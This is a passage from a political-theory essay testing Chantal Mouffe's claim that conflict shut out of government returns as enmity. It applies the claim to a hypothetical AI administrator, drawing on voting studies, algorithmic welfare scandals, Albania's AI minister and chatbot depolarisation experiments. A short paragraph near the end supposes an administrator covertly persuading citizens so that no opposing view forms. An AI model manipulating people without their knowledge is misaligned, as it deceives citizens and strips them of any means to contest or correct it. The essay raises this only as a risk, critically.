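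An agonist can grant that opponents share an idea but deny that this does much to settle their disagreement. Two armies can agree about which bridge they are fighting for and still fight. Mouffe denies that a political settlement can rest on reason alone, which is consistent with opponents understanding each other. This reply works less well for adversaries than for enemies, because adversaries accept each other's right to fight, and to do that they need to see each other as having a claim to liberty and equality. Mouffe thinks people learn this from practices and institutions they identify with, but arguing with opponents is surely one of those practices.

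Knops (2012), in *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation*, tries to derive the possibility of full consensus from Mouffe's own position. Mouffe allows that people can reach partial agreements. Knops argues that some of these must be less partial than others, so a least partial agreement, one that includes everybody's interests, is at least conceivable. This does not follow, because even the least partial agreement may leave out someone's interests, just as even the least distorted flat map of the world is still distorted.

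Knops also explains how people with different ways of life come to understand each other. One person predicts how another will react and, when she is wrong, corrects her picture of the other's life until her predictions succeed. He treats this mutual prediction as agreement, but an AI administrator could predict perfectly how every citizen would vote on the dam, and the city and the village would disagree as much as before.

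Knops's best argument is that critics who call a consensus hegemonic, meaning that it only pretends to include everyone, must be able to describe what it leaves out. This requires comparing the official view with the excluded one, and Knops thinks the comparison already builds a wider understanding that covers both. He discusses a reply by Gürsözlü, who argues that Mouffe needs no neutral standpoint because her democratic principles are themselves one hegemonic project among others. That reply explains how she can have principles, but not how she can tell that someone else's consensus leaves something out. Knops seems right that this takes reasoning about both views. But such reasoning may not settle the disagreement, since officials could understand that the river is sacred to the village and still flood it.

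Yamamoto's *Beyond the Dichotomy of Agonism and Deliberation* reviews several attempts to absorb agonism into deliberative theory and concludes that the choice between the two is "a counterfeit opposition". The choice would still matter in practice under an AI administrator. If every agreement is a step towards one that leaves nobody out, officials can present each new version of the objective as progress and treat the remaining objectors as people it has not yet reached. If Mouffe is right that every agreement excludes someone, officials have to say each time who has lost. Knops would want the objectors to remain free to question everything, which would limit this abuse, although officials would still be tempted to dismiss them.

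### Results that would count

Those who expect reasoning to settle ends could test this by giving camps with different values of *w* the same facts and plenty of time, then checking whether the values converge. Convergence would be strong evidence if people applied the new value to cases they had not discussed, still held it a year later, and knew that the government would act on it. It would be much weaker evidence if they had all consulted an AI assistant. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that assistants tend to agree with their users, and that what matters is whether a change of position follows from reasons or from pressure. Agreement among several AI systems would not be strong evidence either, since their developers use similar data and methods.

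The pluralist case would be stronger if people came to agree on the facts but their values of *w* still differed, especially among people who could state the other side's case to its satisfaction. If this happened in many countries and on many questions, it would be hard to blame the remaining disagreement on ignorance.

Mouffe's claim needs a different test, because informed people could disagree forever even if it were false. A single agreement would refute it if the agreement concerned something people care about, everyone affected accepted it, including those it left worse off, and nobody had reached it by dismissing some objectors as unreasonable. Mouffe would want to know who had decided which people were affected. Researchers could check that in many agreements. If they kept finding that somebody had been left out, they would have good support for her claim as a generalisation about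 politics, but not for her stronger claim that consensus without exclusion is impossible.

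## Does conflict shut out of government return as enmity?

If every agreement leaves somebody out, Mouffe does not expect those people to get used to it. In her 2010 essay she writes that when citizens lack clear democratic sides to identify with, "passions cannot be given a democratic outlet". Citizens then turn to national, religious or ethnic identities, and to moral quarrels in which nobody will negotiate. We can call this the displacement claim.

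Mouffe used the idea that conflict shut out of government returns as enmity to explain right-wing populism in Europe, and did not apply it to AI. But if she is right, an AI administrator with a permanent objective ought to produce even stronger hostility, because voters who disliked its policies would have no other party to turn to.

### The steps of the claim

Mouffe's main example is the working-class voter of the 1990s and 2000s. Social democratic parties courted the middle classes and treated workers' demands as "archaic", while the main parties agreed that there was no alternative to neoliberal globalisation. Populists then offered these voters a "people" to belong to and the hope that things could be different, a hope Mouffe calls illusory. The established parties responded by condemning the populists as evil. Each step in this account could turn out to be false.

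| Step | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The main parties stop offering real alternatives | Enmity grows just as much where the parties are far apart |
| People who disagree find no democratic outlet | They use courts, unions or new parties |
| They identify along national, religious or moral lines | They back challengers with ordinary economic or environmental programmes |
| Opponents come to see each other as evil | They still accept each other's right to stand and to win |

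Mouffe also writes that too much consensus leads to "apathy and disaffection". If both apathy and enmity confirmed her theory, hardly any result could refute it. To test the displacement claim, we have to count apathy as evidence against it, or at least ask her followers to say in advance when they expect apathy and when they expect enmity.

The United States is a problem for the first step. Democrats and Republicans offer voters very different policies on abortion, taxes and climate. Yet Gidron, Adams and Horne, in *American Affective Polarization in Comparative Perspective*, cite a poll in which 40% of those who identified with either party agreed that their opponents were "downright evil". Mouffe's defenders could reply that the two parties agreed about trade and finance for decades, and that conflict moved to moral questions. That may be true, but if the parties' current differences don't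 amount to a real alternative, it is hard to say what would. At the very least, enmity has sources other than convergence.

### What voters do when parties converge

Most of the quantitative evidence concerns the early steps. *What explains mainstream party decline across Europe?* (Spoon and Klüver, 2019) examined more than 100,000 individual votes in 30 elections in 16 European countries between 2001 and 2013. It used party manifestos to place the mainstream parties on a left–right scale. The closer together those parties stood, the more likely their supporters were to leave for a party outside the mainstream.

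This is what Mouffe would expect, but the parties these voters chose fit her account badly. Of those who left, 36% went to communist parties, 26% to green parties and only 13% to nationalist ones. The figures include people who switched for reasons unrelated to convergence, and they end in 2013, before nationalist parties such as Alternative for Germany (AfD) had grown large. Even so, most of these voters seem to have wanted a different left-wing programme rather than a sense of national belonging.

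Counting only the voters who leave a party can also mislead. In Denmark's 2019 election, the Social Democrats moved to the right and lost about as many voters to other left-wing parties as they gained from the right. Cohen, Krause and Abou-Chadi therefore estimated the flows in both directions in *Comparative vote switching*, which covers 156 elections in 18 West European countries. Their measure of convergence runs from about −4, when the main left and right parties are far apart, to 0, when they hold the same position.

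For each point of convergence, mainstream parties lost an extra 0.86% of the electorate to challengers, with a plausible range of 0.19% to 1.55%. They also seem to have won back an extra 0.29%, though that figure could easily be zero. Cohen and his co-authors estimate an 87.5% probability that convergence causes mainstream parties a net loss, which they treat as limited support. Convergence clearly makes voters more likely to switch parties, but the evidence that it shrinks mainstream parties is weaker.

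The one flow that stood out was the mainstream right's net loss of voters to the radical right where the main parties converged. This helps Mouffe's case, since she set out to explain the radical right. But her account centres on former social democratic voters, and Cohen and colleagues found no systematic link between convergence and the decline of the mainstream left.

Grant (2020), in *Crisis and Convergence*, found a much larger effect, but only in bad economic times. He studied more than 350 elections in 22 democracies between 1950 and 2016 and counted the votes for "anti-system" parties, meaning radical parties that neither join governments nor keep them in office. The table gives his predictions for a severe recession, in which income per head fell by about 3% in the year before the election.

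| Mainstream parties | Predicted anti-system vote in a severe recession |
|---|---|
| Close together | About 16% |
| Far apart | About 7% |

When the economy was growing, the distance between the parties made almost no difference. Grant suggests that voters may not mind a cross-party agreement on a formula that raises living standards. He also considered whether the cause runs the other way, since a strong group of outsiders in parliament can force old rivals into coalition and make them look alike. When he allowed for the anti-system vote at the previous election, the effects shrank by up to half but did not disappear. The role of the economy may be one reason earlier studies conflicted, with some finding a weak or even negative link.

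A change of vote is weak evidence of what people feel. Grant and Tilley (2023), in *Why the left has more to lose from ideological convergence than the right*, used surveys from 71 elections to study attachment to parties. People who saw clear differences between the mainstream parties were more likely to feel close to one of them. A one-standard-deviation increase in the perceived difference was associated with about 35% higher odds of attachment. This held even among people whose views were equally close to their party's position, so they apparently wanted a distinct side as well as a policy they liked, much as Mouffe thinks.

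Grant and Tilley also ran an experiment in Germany in 2019. Supporters of a mainstream party who read about policies on which the parties had converged were more likely to give up their attachment to it than those who read about policies on which the parties differed. This is good evidence that convergence causes supporters to lose their attachment. But someone can stop feeling close to the Social Democrats without coming to see anyone as an enemy.

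None of these studies measured enmity. A vote for a green party or a new left-wing party is itself a democratic outlet, and by Mouffe's own standards it may be a healthy one. The studies therefore support the idea that people look for an alternative when the main parties offer no choice, and they show that in a democracy people usually find one. An AI administrator with a permanent objective would remove such alternatives. We can't infer from these studies what would happen then, because every voter in them could still vote the government out.

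### The economy, immigration and the media

The economy is the most obvious rival explanation. Gidron, Adams and Horne, in *How Ideology, Economics and Institutions Shape Affective Polarization in Democratic Polities*, compared 20 democracies between 1996 and 2015. Supporters of rival parties disliked each other more where unemployment and inequality were high, and also where institutions were majoritarian. The second finding is a problem for agonists, because majoritarian institutions usually give voters the clearest choice between a government and an opposition.

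Guiso, Morelli and colleagues add that established parties suffered more after the financial crisis in countries whose governments had little room to spend. A government that can't afford a different policy also has no alternative to offer, so this finding fits both explanations.

If the only problem were that nobody spoke for voters worried about immigration, mainstream parties should gain by speaking for them. In *When everyone talks about migration*, Schwörer, Engler and Fernández-García find that these parties shift to the right "and still lose". The shift may make the radical right's main cause look respectable. Mouffe could reply that the parties have converged again, this time on the radical right's position, and that she wanted the left to offer a rival cause. Few large parties have done that for long enough to show whether it works.

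Gidron, Adams and colleagues provide more direct evidence against Mouffe in *Beyond Observational Relationships*. In 2021 they asked some of their 11,001 respondents in ten Western countries to describe how parties clash over economic issues such as taxes, and others to describe clashes over cultural issues such as national identity. A control group wrote about a holiday. Compared with the control group, both other groups trusted their political opponents slightly less to do what was right for the country. Mouffe recommends an open contest between left and right because she expects it to limit hostility, but thinking about economic conflict reduced trust about as much as thinking about cultural conflict.

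The effect was tiny, about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and a few minutes of writing cannot reproduce the effects of spending years in an organised party. A respondent can also distrust her opponents' judgement and still accept their right to govern. The experiment counts against the idea that conflict between parties in itself calms people, but it has little bearing on the claim that such conflict is safer than its absence.

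The media may matter too. Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, used a language model to classify more than 17 million German tweets from 2021 to 2023. About a third of the tweets on trending topics were antagonising, meaning they presented a person or group as an enemy or demeaned them, compared with 18% in a random sample from the same platform. Trending topics therefore make politics look angrier than ordinary conversation. But users retweeted antagonising tweets 1.6 times as often as neutral ones and issue-based criticism 2.2 times as often, so they did not favour enmity in particular.

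The share of antagonising tweets rose from 28% to 37% between two ten-month periods, the first beginning in October 2021. Germany's grand coalition of the two biggest parties ended that December, so voters had a large mainstream opposition again for most of this time. The war in Ukraine and higher energy prices may explain the rise, but a return to ordinary party conflict was evidently not enough to prevent it.

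### Central banks as a counter-case

Taking decisions away from politicians is not enough to create enemies, since independent central banks have few. New Zealand made its central bank independent in 1989, Britain gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997, and the European Central Bank (ECB) took over monetary policy for the euro area in 1999. People can lose their jobs or homes when interest rates rise, yet borrowers have seldom marched on the Bank of England, and even those who resent its decisions rarely describe its economists as enemies of the people.

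The Bank of England resembles the AI policy maker in the school dispute. The British government sets its inflation target, and Parliament could take back control of interest rates with an ordinary law. Voters who lose from high rates can also ask politicians for lower taxes or higher benefits. People put up with delegating one instrument while everything around it remains open to dispute, but an AI administrator in charge of all policy would leave them nothing else to contest.

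The ECB is harder to change and has met more hostility. Its mandate is in a treaty that can be amended only if every member state agrees, and it decides for itself what rate of inflation counts as stable prices. When it opened its new headquarters in Frankfurt in March 2015, protesters set fire to police cars. Two years earlier, opponents of the euro rescue had founded the Alternative for Germany (AfD). They chose the name in response to Chancellor Angela Merkel's view that the rescue had no alternative. The party later made immigration and national identity its main causes.

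That sequence follows Mouffe's steps closely, but it is only one case. The arrival of about a million refugees in Germany in 2015 explains the party's later growth at least as well. The ECB also had to act during a far worse crisis than most central banks face, so its weaker accountability may not be what made people angry.

Powerful people can be hostile to a central bank too. In 2019 Donald Trump publicly asked whether the chairman of the US Federal Reserve or the president of China was America's bigger enemy. Trump had nominated the chairman himself, and as president he had little basis for saying that politics had shut him out.

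### Exam grades, Robodebt and Dutch childcare benefits

Automated decisions have also provoked anger. Powell (2024), in *Objectivity vs affect*, studied data-based public consultation and concluded that overvaluing calculable knowledge may create conditions for political extremism where people have no agonistic way to use the data. Three well-known scandals allow a rougher check. In each, a government relied on a calculation to decide what people were owed, though none involved an AI administrator and two hardly involved AI at all.

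England cancelled its school-leaving exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, calculated A-level grades with a statistical model. Teachers ranked their pupils, and the model fitted the ranking to the school's past results. It lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed. A brilliant pupil could hardly get a top grade at a school where nobody had recently earned one. Very small classes, which are more common in private schools, kept their teachers' grades.

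Pupils gathered outside the education ministry and swore at "the algorithm". The government gave way four days after publishing the results. The model had largely worked as Ofqual intended, keeping national results close to those of earlier years, although the prime minister, Boris Johnson, later blamed a "mutant algorithm". The share of A and A* grades would have risen from about 25% to 28% under the model, but was 38% after the reversal. The pupils had attacked the rule that a school's past should count against its present pupils, and in doing so they overturned Ofqual's objective of keeping national results stable.

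From the mid-2010s, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used tax records to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The system spread a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging would show her earning 1,000 dollars every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden income while claiming. She would have to find old payslips to prove that she owed nothing.

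The scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. At first, they each disputed their own letter as a mistake. Campaigners then collected hundreds of stories, noticed that they involved the same calculation, and attacked the averaging rule. Lawyers brought test cases, and in 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging had no proper legal basis. The Labor opposition promised a royal commission and held it after winning the 2022 election.

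**Dutch childcare benefits.** The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, sometimes over a missing signature, and demanded that they repay a full year's benefit. A risk model helped select claims for checking and counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. But the worst of the harm came from the all-or-nothing repayment rule, which officials chose and judges upheld for years. Parents fought the accusation first, then the discrimination behind it. One member of parliament from a governing party and one from the opposition took up their cause, and the government resigned in January 2021.

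| Case | What people mainly attacked | Who treated whom as an enemy | Time until the policy changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English grades | The rule tying grades to a school's past | Neither side, for the most part | Four days |
| Robodebt | Single errors, then the averaging rule | Ministers warned claimants as suspected cheats | About four years |
| Dutch benefits | The accusation of fraud, then the use of nationality | Officials treated parents as fraudsters | More than a decade |

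In the three cases, the protesters usually started from an unjust result and worked back to the rule that produced it. Their main target was never the claim to neutrality, which counts slightly against the view that people will rebel against the very idea of neutral calculation.

In the two benefits cases, the state directed enmity at citizens. An Australian minister warned on television that people who cheated the welfare system might end up in prison. Mouffe's remark that a moral frontier leaves no room for an adversary applies well here, because a government does not negotiate with a cheat. The affected citizens mostly responded through courts, newspapers and parliament. Two months after the Dutch government resigned, the prime minister's party came first again in the election. An anti-immigration party won the 2023 election, but many of the wronged parents came from immigrant families,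 so it makes little sense to call that result their revenge.

All three countries had independent courts and competitive elections, so the cases are evidence of what people do with conflict when they have outlets for it, even slow ones. The cases would have seriously challenged Mouffe's view only if those outlets had been closed and nobody had turned hostile.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania seems to come closer to a test. Diella began in early 2025 as a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, made it a minister and promised it would rid public tenders of corruption. Opposition members protested noisily when Rama presented it to parliament, and they did not take part in the vote on his government. They called the appointment unconstitutional and said it would hide corruption.

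Diella's actual powers were very different from those Rama announced. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and humans still made the purchasing decisions. In December 2025, prosecutors had the head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The suspected corruption was in the human part of the system.

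Thirty-nine lawmakers from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the presidential decrees connected with the appointment. They argued that the government had created a ministerial structure and assigned powers with no basis in the constitution or the law. A majority of the court rejected the request on October 8, 2026, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The court found that the lawmakers lacked standing to bring such a dispute, that the challenged provisions had no independent constitutional effect, and that the case did not concern an actual office-holder whose appointment it could review.

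The lawmakers lost, but the court stressed that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, or the accountability that goes with them. If the government ever lets Diella award a contract on its own, the government's opponents can cite this principle, though they will still need a court that agrees to hear the case. Repeated refusals on grounds of standing would look like the closed outlet in Mouffe's second step, but a single refusal does not.

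Albanian politics has been hostile during Diella's time in office. In the winter of 2025–26, protesters in Tirana threw petrol bombs at government buildings after prosecutors accused the deputy prime minister of corruption. At about the time of the ruling, Albanian Daily News reported a rally outside parliament against a proposed territorial reform. Neither protest was about Diella. The two main parties had treated each other as enemies long before Diella took office, and in 2019 most opposition members gave up their seats in parliament.

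Albania offers little evidence about displacement because Diella has taken hardly any decisions out of politics. Even if enmity there were greater in 2026 than in 2024, several other explanations would be better than displacement. The opposition treated Diella as Rama's instrument and Rama as the opponent, as Mouffe's categories would suggest.

### Suppression instead of enmity

Excluded conflict might not return at all. *Erasing Agonism* (2026), an article in *Philosophy & Social Criticism*, argues that algorithmic governance goes further in suppressing contestation than Leviathan, Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign.

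Hobbes helps to explain how that could be. His sovereign rules by commands, which a subject can hear, disobey and be punished for disobeying. Hobbes even let a condemned man resist his executioner. Software often issues no command. If a benefits website shows each visitor only the payments the system classes her as eligible for, someone it wrongly rules out has nothing to disobey and may never learn that there was anything to claim. In *The Ascendance Of Algorithmic Tyranny*, Törnberg and Uitermark similarly describe digital platforms as a "new, stealthier form of domination".

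The three scandals give this thesis some support. English pupils all received their grades on the same morning, compared them within minutes and won within days. Robodebt letters arrived one at a time, over years, and many people paid because they assumed they had made a mistake. Dutch parents were even more isolated. The delay before people won seems to have depended less on how unjust the decision was than on how quickly they discovered that others were in the same position. A system that gives everybody a different decision at a different time, with no explanation, could prevent that discovery indefinitely.

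Displacement might also follow suppression. People may say nothing for ten years because each believes she is alone, then learn that she is not and become far angrier than they would have been at the start. Allowing for this sequence would save both theories but make them harder to test. A fairer test is to track hostility while the contest is dying down. Mouffe is right if people become more hostile to those they blame as complaints and turnout fall, and the suppression thesis is right, at least for the period studied, if hostility falls too.

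The difference matters for the whole case against an AI administrator. The displacement claim gives anyone who wants a peaceful country a reason to object, whatever they think of democracy, because it implies that shutting out conflict is dangerous. If the suppression thesis is right, agonists lose that argument and would have to persuade people that a quiet society in which nobody can fight for a different policy is bad even if it stays quiet. Many people would agree, but some would happily accept such a society.

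### Good results, surveillance and persuasion

An AI administrator might prevent displacement by governing well. Grant's finding that convergence hardly matters while the economy grows suggests that prosperity can make up for a lack of choice. But this protection may fail in a recession, because voters without a real opposition cannot replace the government and keep the system, so they can only turn against the system as a whole. Grant also found that anti-system parties did better under grand coalitions, even after allowing for how similar the parties' programmes were, though he warns that the success of anti-system parties may itself force such coalitions. An administrator with no opposition would resemble a permanent grand coalition, and might look secure through decades of growth but have very little support to fall back on in a recession.

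Good results also won't satisfy someone who rejects the measure of success. Cheap electricity will not win over the believer who holds the river sacred. But she may be in a small minority, and an administrator that kept 95% of the population content might easily survive her hostility. Mouffe warns about conflicts that can divide a society, and not every exclusion creates such a conflict.

Surveillance can keep people from acting on their anger for a very long time, as in North Korea, which has existed since 1948. But it also makes people hide what they think, so a government learns less about how hostile they are. The economist Timur Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants. East Germany had one of the densest networks of informers in history, yet its government collapsed within weeks once people saw how many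 others felt as they did. AI could watch people more closely than any secret police, so 1989 may be a poor guide to whether a government by AI would fall.

An administrator could also try to talk people out of their objections. If it gave them good reasons and left them free to disagree, this would just be argument. It would probably work best on questions that people do not feel strongly about. The Habermas Machine, for example, changed nobody's position on Brexit. If the administrator instead influenced people without their knowledge, it might prevent enmity by keeping anybody from forming an opposing view. But those who found out would have excellent grounds for treating it as an enemy, which is a risk that an honest government does not run.

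### How to measure antagonism

Limited measures have held back research on displacement. According to *Affective polarization in Europe*, researchers tracking hostility between European party supporters over time have only one kind of survey question to use, which asks people how much they like or dislike each party on a scale from 0 to 10. A score of 0 could come from someone who thinks a party's tax policy is disastrous or from someone who wants its leaders in prison. The scale therefore can't show whether people see a party as an adversary or an enemy, which is the distinction Mouffe's theory is about.

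The survey question about whether opponents are "downright evil" comes closer to measuring enmity, but a person can answer yes and still calmly accept the other party's victory.

Pournaki and Olbrich designed their classification of tweets around this difference. "Antagonization" denies an opponent's legitimacy or demeans him personally, while "criticism" attacks what he does but accepts his place in politics. They note that these are not Mouffe's categories. Agonistic politics can be passionate and rude, but their classification counts a tweet that calls a minister an idiot as antagonization even if its author would defend her right to hold office. The two researchers disagreed about 256 of the first 1,000 tweets they classified by hand, which suggests that the line is hard to draw even with a definition.

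Another drawback of using text to study AI government is that people can be hostile without showing it in what they write. Under surveillance they probably would not show it, so a country where the administrator read every message might score very well even if its people were hostile.

Researchers would get better measures by asking people what they are prepared to let their opponents do. They could ask whether the other side should be allowed to hold rallies, stand for office and take power if it wins, and whether respondents would accept a policy they hate if they could try to reverse it the next year. Researchers could also add records of behaviour, such as threats against officials, and use survey methods that conceal each person's answer from everyone, including the interviewer.

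With such measures, researchers could test the displacement claim properly. Suppose forty cities adopt the same AI system for assigning school places, with the same weight on family choice. In twenty of them, chosen by lot, parents can vote on the weight every year, and in the other twenty it is fixed for ten years. Some cities with a vote would change the weight, so researchers would mainly compare those that kept it with the cities that had no vote, since the losing camp would get the same schools in both. If Mouffe is right, losing parents in the cities with no vote should become less willing to let the other camp campaign and win, and some should start to describe the dispute in terms of religion, nationality or good and evil. If they merely lose interest, that would support the suppression thesis. The study would have to last long enough to include a year when the system did badly, because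 Grant's results suggest that the two groups of cities might look the same until then.

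## Can a welfare optimiser answer the need to belong to a side?

A parent in a city with a yearly vote might lose every time and still prefer it to a city with a fixed weight, even if the schools were identical. Mouffe's theory suggests this is because the vote gives her a side to belong to, which she cannot get from a school place.

### Freud, Spinoza and the passions

Mouffe calls the feelings that hold such a side together "passions". In *The affects of democracy* (2018), she defines them as affects that people share and that politics mobilises to form a "we" and a "they". The term does not cover emotions in general, since a person can be angry on her own.

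Mouffe takes the idea mainly from Sigmund Freud. In *Group Psychology and the Analysis of the Ego* (1921), Freud argued that Eros, or love in a very wide sense, holds a church or an army together. The members identify with one another because they have all put the same leader in the place of their "ego ideal", the standard by which they measure themselves. Public Seminar's *the politics of incorporation* (2017) quotes Laclau's reading, in which the leader's position depends on the distance between the ego and its ideal. Members hand the ideal over to a leader who stands above them when the distance is great, but the leader can be one of them when it is small. Mouffe adds that different kinds of politics can direct this energy towards different causes. Workers, for example, are not nationalists or socialists by nature.

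Mouffe takes from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza a distinction between an affection, which is what happens to a body when another body acts on it, and an affect, which moves a person to want something and act. For example, a mother who marches with two hundred other parents for reserved school places may come home wanting her side to win, while a leaflet making the same case might never have made her want that. Spinoza also held that only a stronger, opposed affect can displace an affect. Mouffe concludes that democrats will not win over a nationalist by telling him his fears are irrational, and that they have to offer him something he could care about more. She therefore wants to mobilise passions for democratic ends rather than remove them from public life.

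Mouffe thinks the aggregative and deliberative models of democracy both miss the need to belong to a side because they start from individuals with their own interests or moral reasons. On either model, a political side is just a group of people who happen to want or believe the same thing.

Engelken-Jorge (2010), in *“Pasiones”, identidades colectivas y deliberación*, replies that Habermas does give collective identity a role. Habermas relies on it for solidarity between citizens who will never meet, and thinks they can keep that solidarity and drop their hostility to outsiders. Engelken-Jorge accuses Mouffe of an unfounded pessimism about human nature, and she is certainly more pessimistic than Habermas. According to Mihai's *Theorizing Agonistic Emotions*, Mouffe thinks collective identification presupposes a "they" at whom people direct their aggression. Freud wrote in *Civilization and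 Its Discontents* (1930) that people can always unite in love so long as somebody is left over to hate.

### Why a victory cannot be handed down

An optimiser could try to count belonging as one more good. Engineers would add a term to *S* for how attached people feel to some group, and the system would fund choirs and street festivals until the score stopped rising. Many lonely people would be better off. But people who belong to a side usually also want it to win by its own efforts.

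Suppose that in one city the camp favouring social mix spends two years campaigning and wins a vote that sets *w* at 0.5. In another city, the system calculates that 0.5 is best and sets it. The schools are the same, so *P*, *M* and *S* are the same, but only the first city's campaigners have won anything. The philosopher Jon Elster used the term "essentially by-products" for states that people cannot bring about by aiming at them directly. A similar limit applies to what a benefactor can give. For example, a chess player who learns that her opponent let her win can no longer enjoy it as a win.

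The system could, however, hold a real vote. With *w* at 0.5, plan B scores 0.05 higher than plan A. If there is a 40% chance that voters will choose plan A, the expected loss from letting them decide is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. So if the contest is worth more than 0.02 on the same scale, a consistent optimiser should call the vote and obey the result. It can meet the need to belong to a side if it gives up governing on that question.

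This solution has two drawbacks. First, the system calculated the welfare loss with *w* at 0.5, but the camps disagree about the value of *w*. At 0.7, plan A is better, and a vote for plan B causes the loss. Second, the vote has to bind the system even when the system predicts a bad result. If it may cancel any vote that it predicts will reduce welfare too much, campaigners can win only when their victory matters little.

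Many parents would gladly take a good school place without campaigning for it, and Mouffe doesn't estimate how many people need a political side. Psychologists have studied the more basic question of how little it takes for people to favour a group.

### Tajfel's experiments

*Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970) describes how the social psychologist Henri Tajfel divided schoolboys in Bristol into groups. He told them he was grouping them by how they estimated numbers of dots, or by whether they preferred paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky, but he assigned them at random. The boys did not know who else was in their group, as FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect* explains. Each boy then divided rewards between two anonymous boys, never including himself.

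The boys chose from rows of paired numbers. One row had thirteen options, ranging from 7 points for a boy in the chooser's group and 1 for a boy in the other group, to 19 for the first boy and 25 for the second.

| Own group | Other group | Total | What the choice achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 8 | The biggest lead over the other group |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | Equality |
| 19 | 25 | 44 | The most for the chooser's group, and the most overall |

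A boy who wanted the most points for his own group would have chosen 19 for it and 25 for the other group, and so would a welfare optimiser that counted points. But Tajfel and his colleagues reported in 1971 that the combined total hardly influenced the boys, while the wish to be ahead of the other group clearly did, even when it meant fewer points for their own. Many choices were a compromise between equality and favouritism.

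*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) objects that the experiment removed everything people normally use to divide things fairly, such as merit, need and past favours, which left the boys with only the group label. They may also have guessed what the experimenter expected. This is a good reason not to infer the strength of favouritism in ordinary life from the laboratory, but favouritism itself is still very common. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* reports that people in every country studied were more generous to members of their own group, although the size of the difference varied a great deal. Overall, the odds of a generous choice were more than four times as high for members of the same group. Generally generous people discriminated more than selfish people did, so the favouritism looks more like kindness directed mainly at one's own group than like malice.

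Other experiments also suggest that favouring one's own group is different from hating another. *Is there prejudice from thin air?* reports that people placed in trivial groups rated their own group more highly, but it did not reproduce an earlier finding that making people angry gave them an automatic bias against the other group. In the early 1990s the psychologist Amélie Mummendey and her colleagues had people hand out unpleasant noises instead of money, and most of the favouritism disappeared. It tended to come back when the group was a minority or had low status, which may be a warning about groups like the river community.

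Overall, this research supports Mouffe's claim that people take sides very easily, but it gives little support to Freud's stronger idea that a group needs someone to hate.

### Does hostility follow disagreement?

Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and how warmly they feel towards its opponents. If the gap came only from disagreement about policy, an optimiser could narrow it by finding policies that both sides liked.

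The evidence is divided. Lilla Orr and Gregory Huber asked Americans in 2020 to rate imaginary people, and found that party mattered much less once respondents also knew the person's policy views. Much of the apparent hostility between parties was therefore dislike of what respondents assumed the other side believed. In 2022 Nicholas Dias and Yphtach Lelkes argued instead that policy views matter largely because they reveal which party someone belongs to.

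Hostility and disagreement can also move in opposite directions. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that after the release of ChatGPT, online political comments became more polarised in content but less hostile, among both liberals and conservatives. Mouffe's idea of an adversary requires this to be possible. But people may have felt just as hostile as before and let the software make their replies more polite.

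### Football instead of politics

Defenders of an optimiser can accept that people need a side but deny that it has to be political. A football club offers colours, songs, a rival and victories that its players have to earn. Mouffe's premise supports this reply, because if the energy that binds groups has no natural object, it could attach to a club as easily as to a party.

Rulers have relied on sporting rivalries to meet this need before, and it has sometimes failed. In Constantinople, the Blues and the Greens, rival groups of chariot-racing supporters, usually fought each other. In 532 they united against the emperor Justinian and burned much of the city centre, and his troops killed perhaps 30,000 people in the racecourse. Chariot racing had gone on for centuries without anything on that scale, so the case shows only that sporting loyalties can turn political under a ruler whom people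 cannot vote out.

A more general problem is that a cup final doesn't settle any question about schools. A mother who campaigns for reserved places mainly because she enjoys the company might be just as happy in a choir, but a choir can't replace the campaign if she thinks equality requires those places. Local life might serve her better, since a village that runs its own school has something real to argue about, but then the village makes those decisions instead of the optimiser.

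### Can AI make opponents like each other?

Defenders can also hope that AI will reduce the hostility between sides while leaving the sides in place. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, tested chatbots that played a typical supporter of the other party, in five studies with 3,960 Americans. One clear advantage was that people were less reluctant to talk to the bots. Participants would on average spend 9.65 minutes reflecting on their own death to avoid three minutes with a live opponent, but only 5.06 minutes to avoid a bot.

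Talking to the bot for ten minutes raised people's warmth towards the other party by 4.3 points out of 100. The bots were more extreme than real party supporters, but Democrats had misjudged Republicans so badly that talking to the Republican bot still made their views of Republicans more accurate. In another study, 67% of people who had talked to such a bot then chose a conversation with a real opponent over reflecting on death, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs. But the warmth mostly faded. When the researchers followed up a group of Democrats, a gain of nearly 10 points had shrunk within a week to about 1, which could easily be zero.

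In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied both the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant. They compared each version with a bot that belonged to the participant's party and agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Change in affective polarisation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| From the other party, agreeing | −5.3 points | People felt warmer towards the other party |
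| From their own party, disagreeing | −3.1 points | People felt cooler towards their own party |

The 1,983 participants did not change their positions on the issue they discussed. The effects on their feelings had disappeared by the time the researchers asked again, at least four weeks later.

*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports that people who argued for their own position with an AI partner became less polarised than people who argued against it, a result an agonist would like. Overall, though, the AI dialogues reduced polarisation no more than a task without AI.

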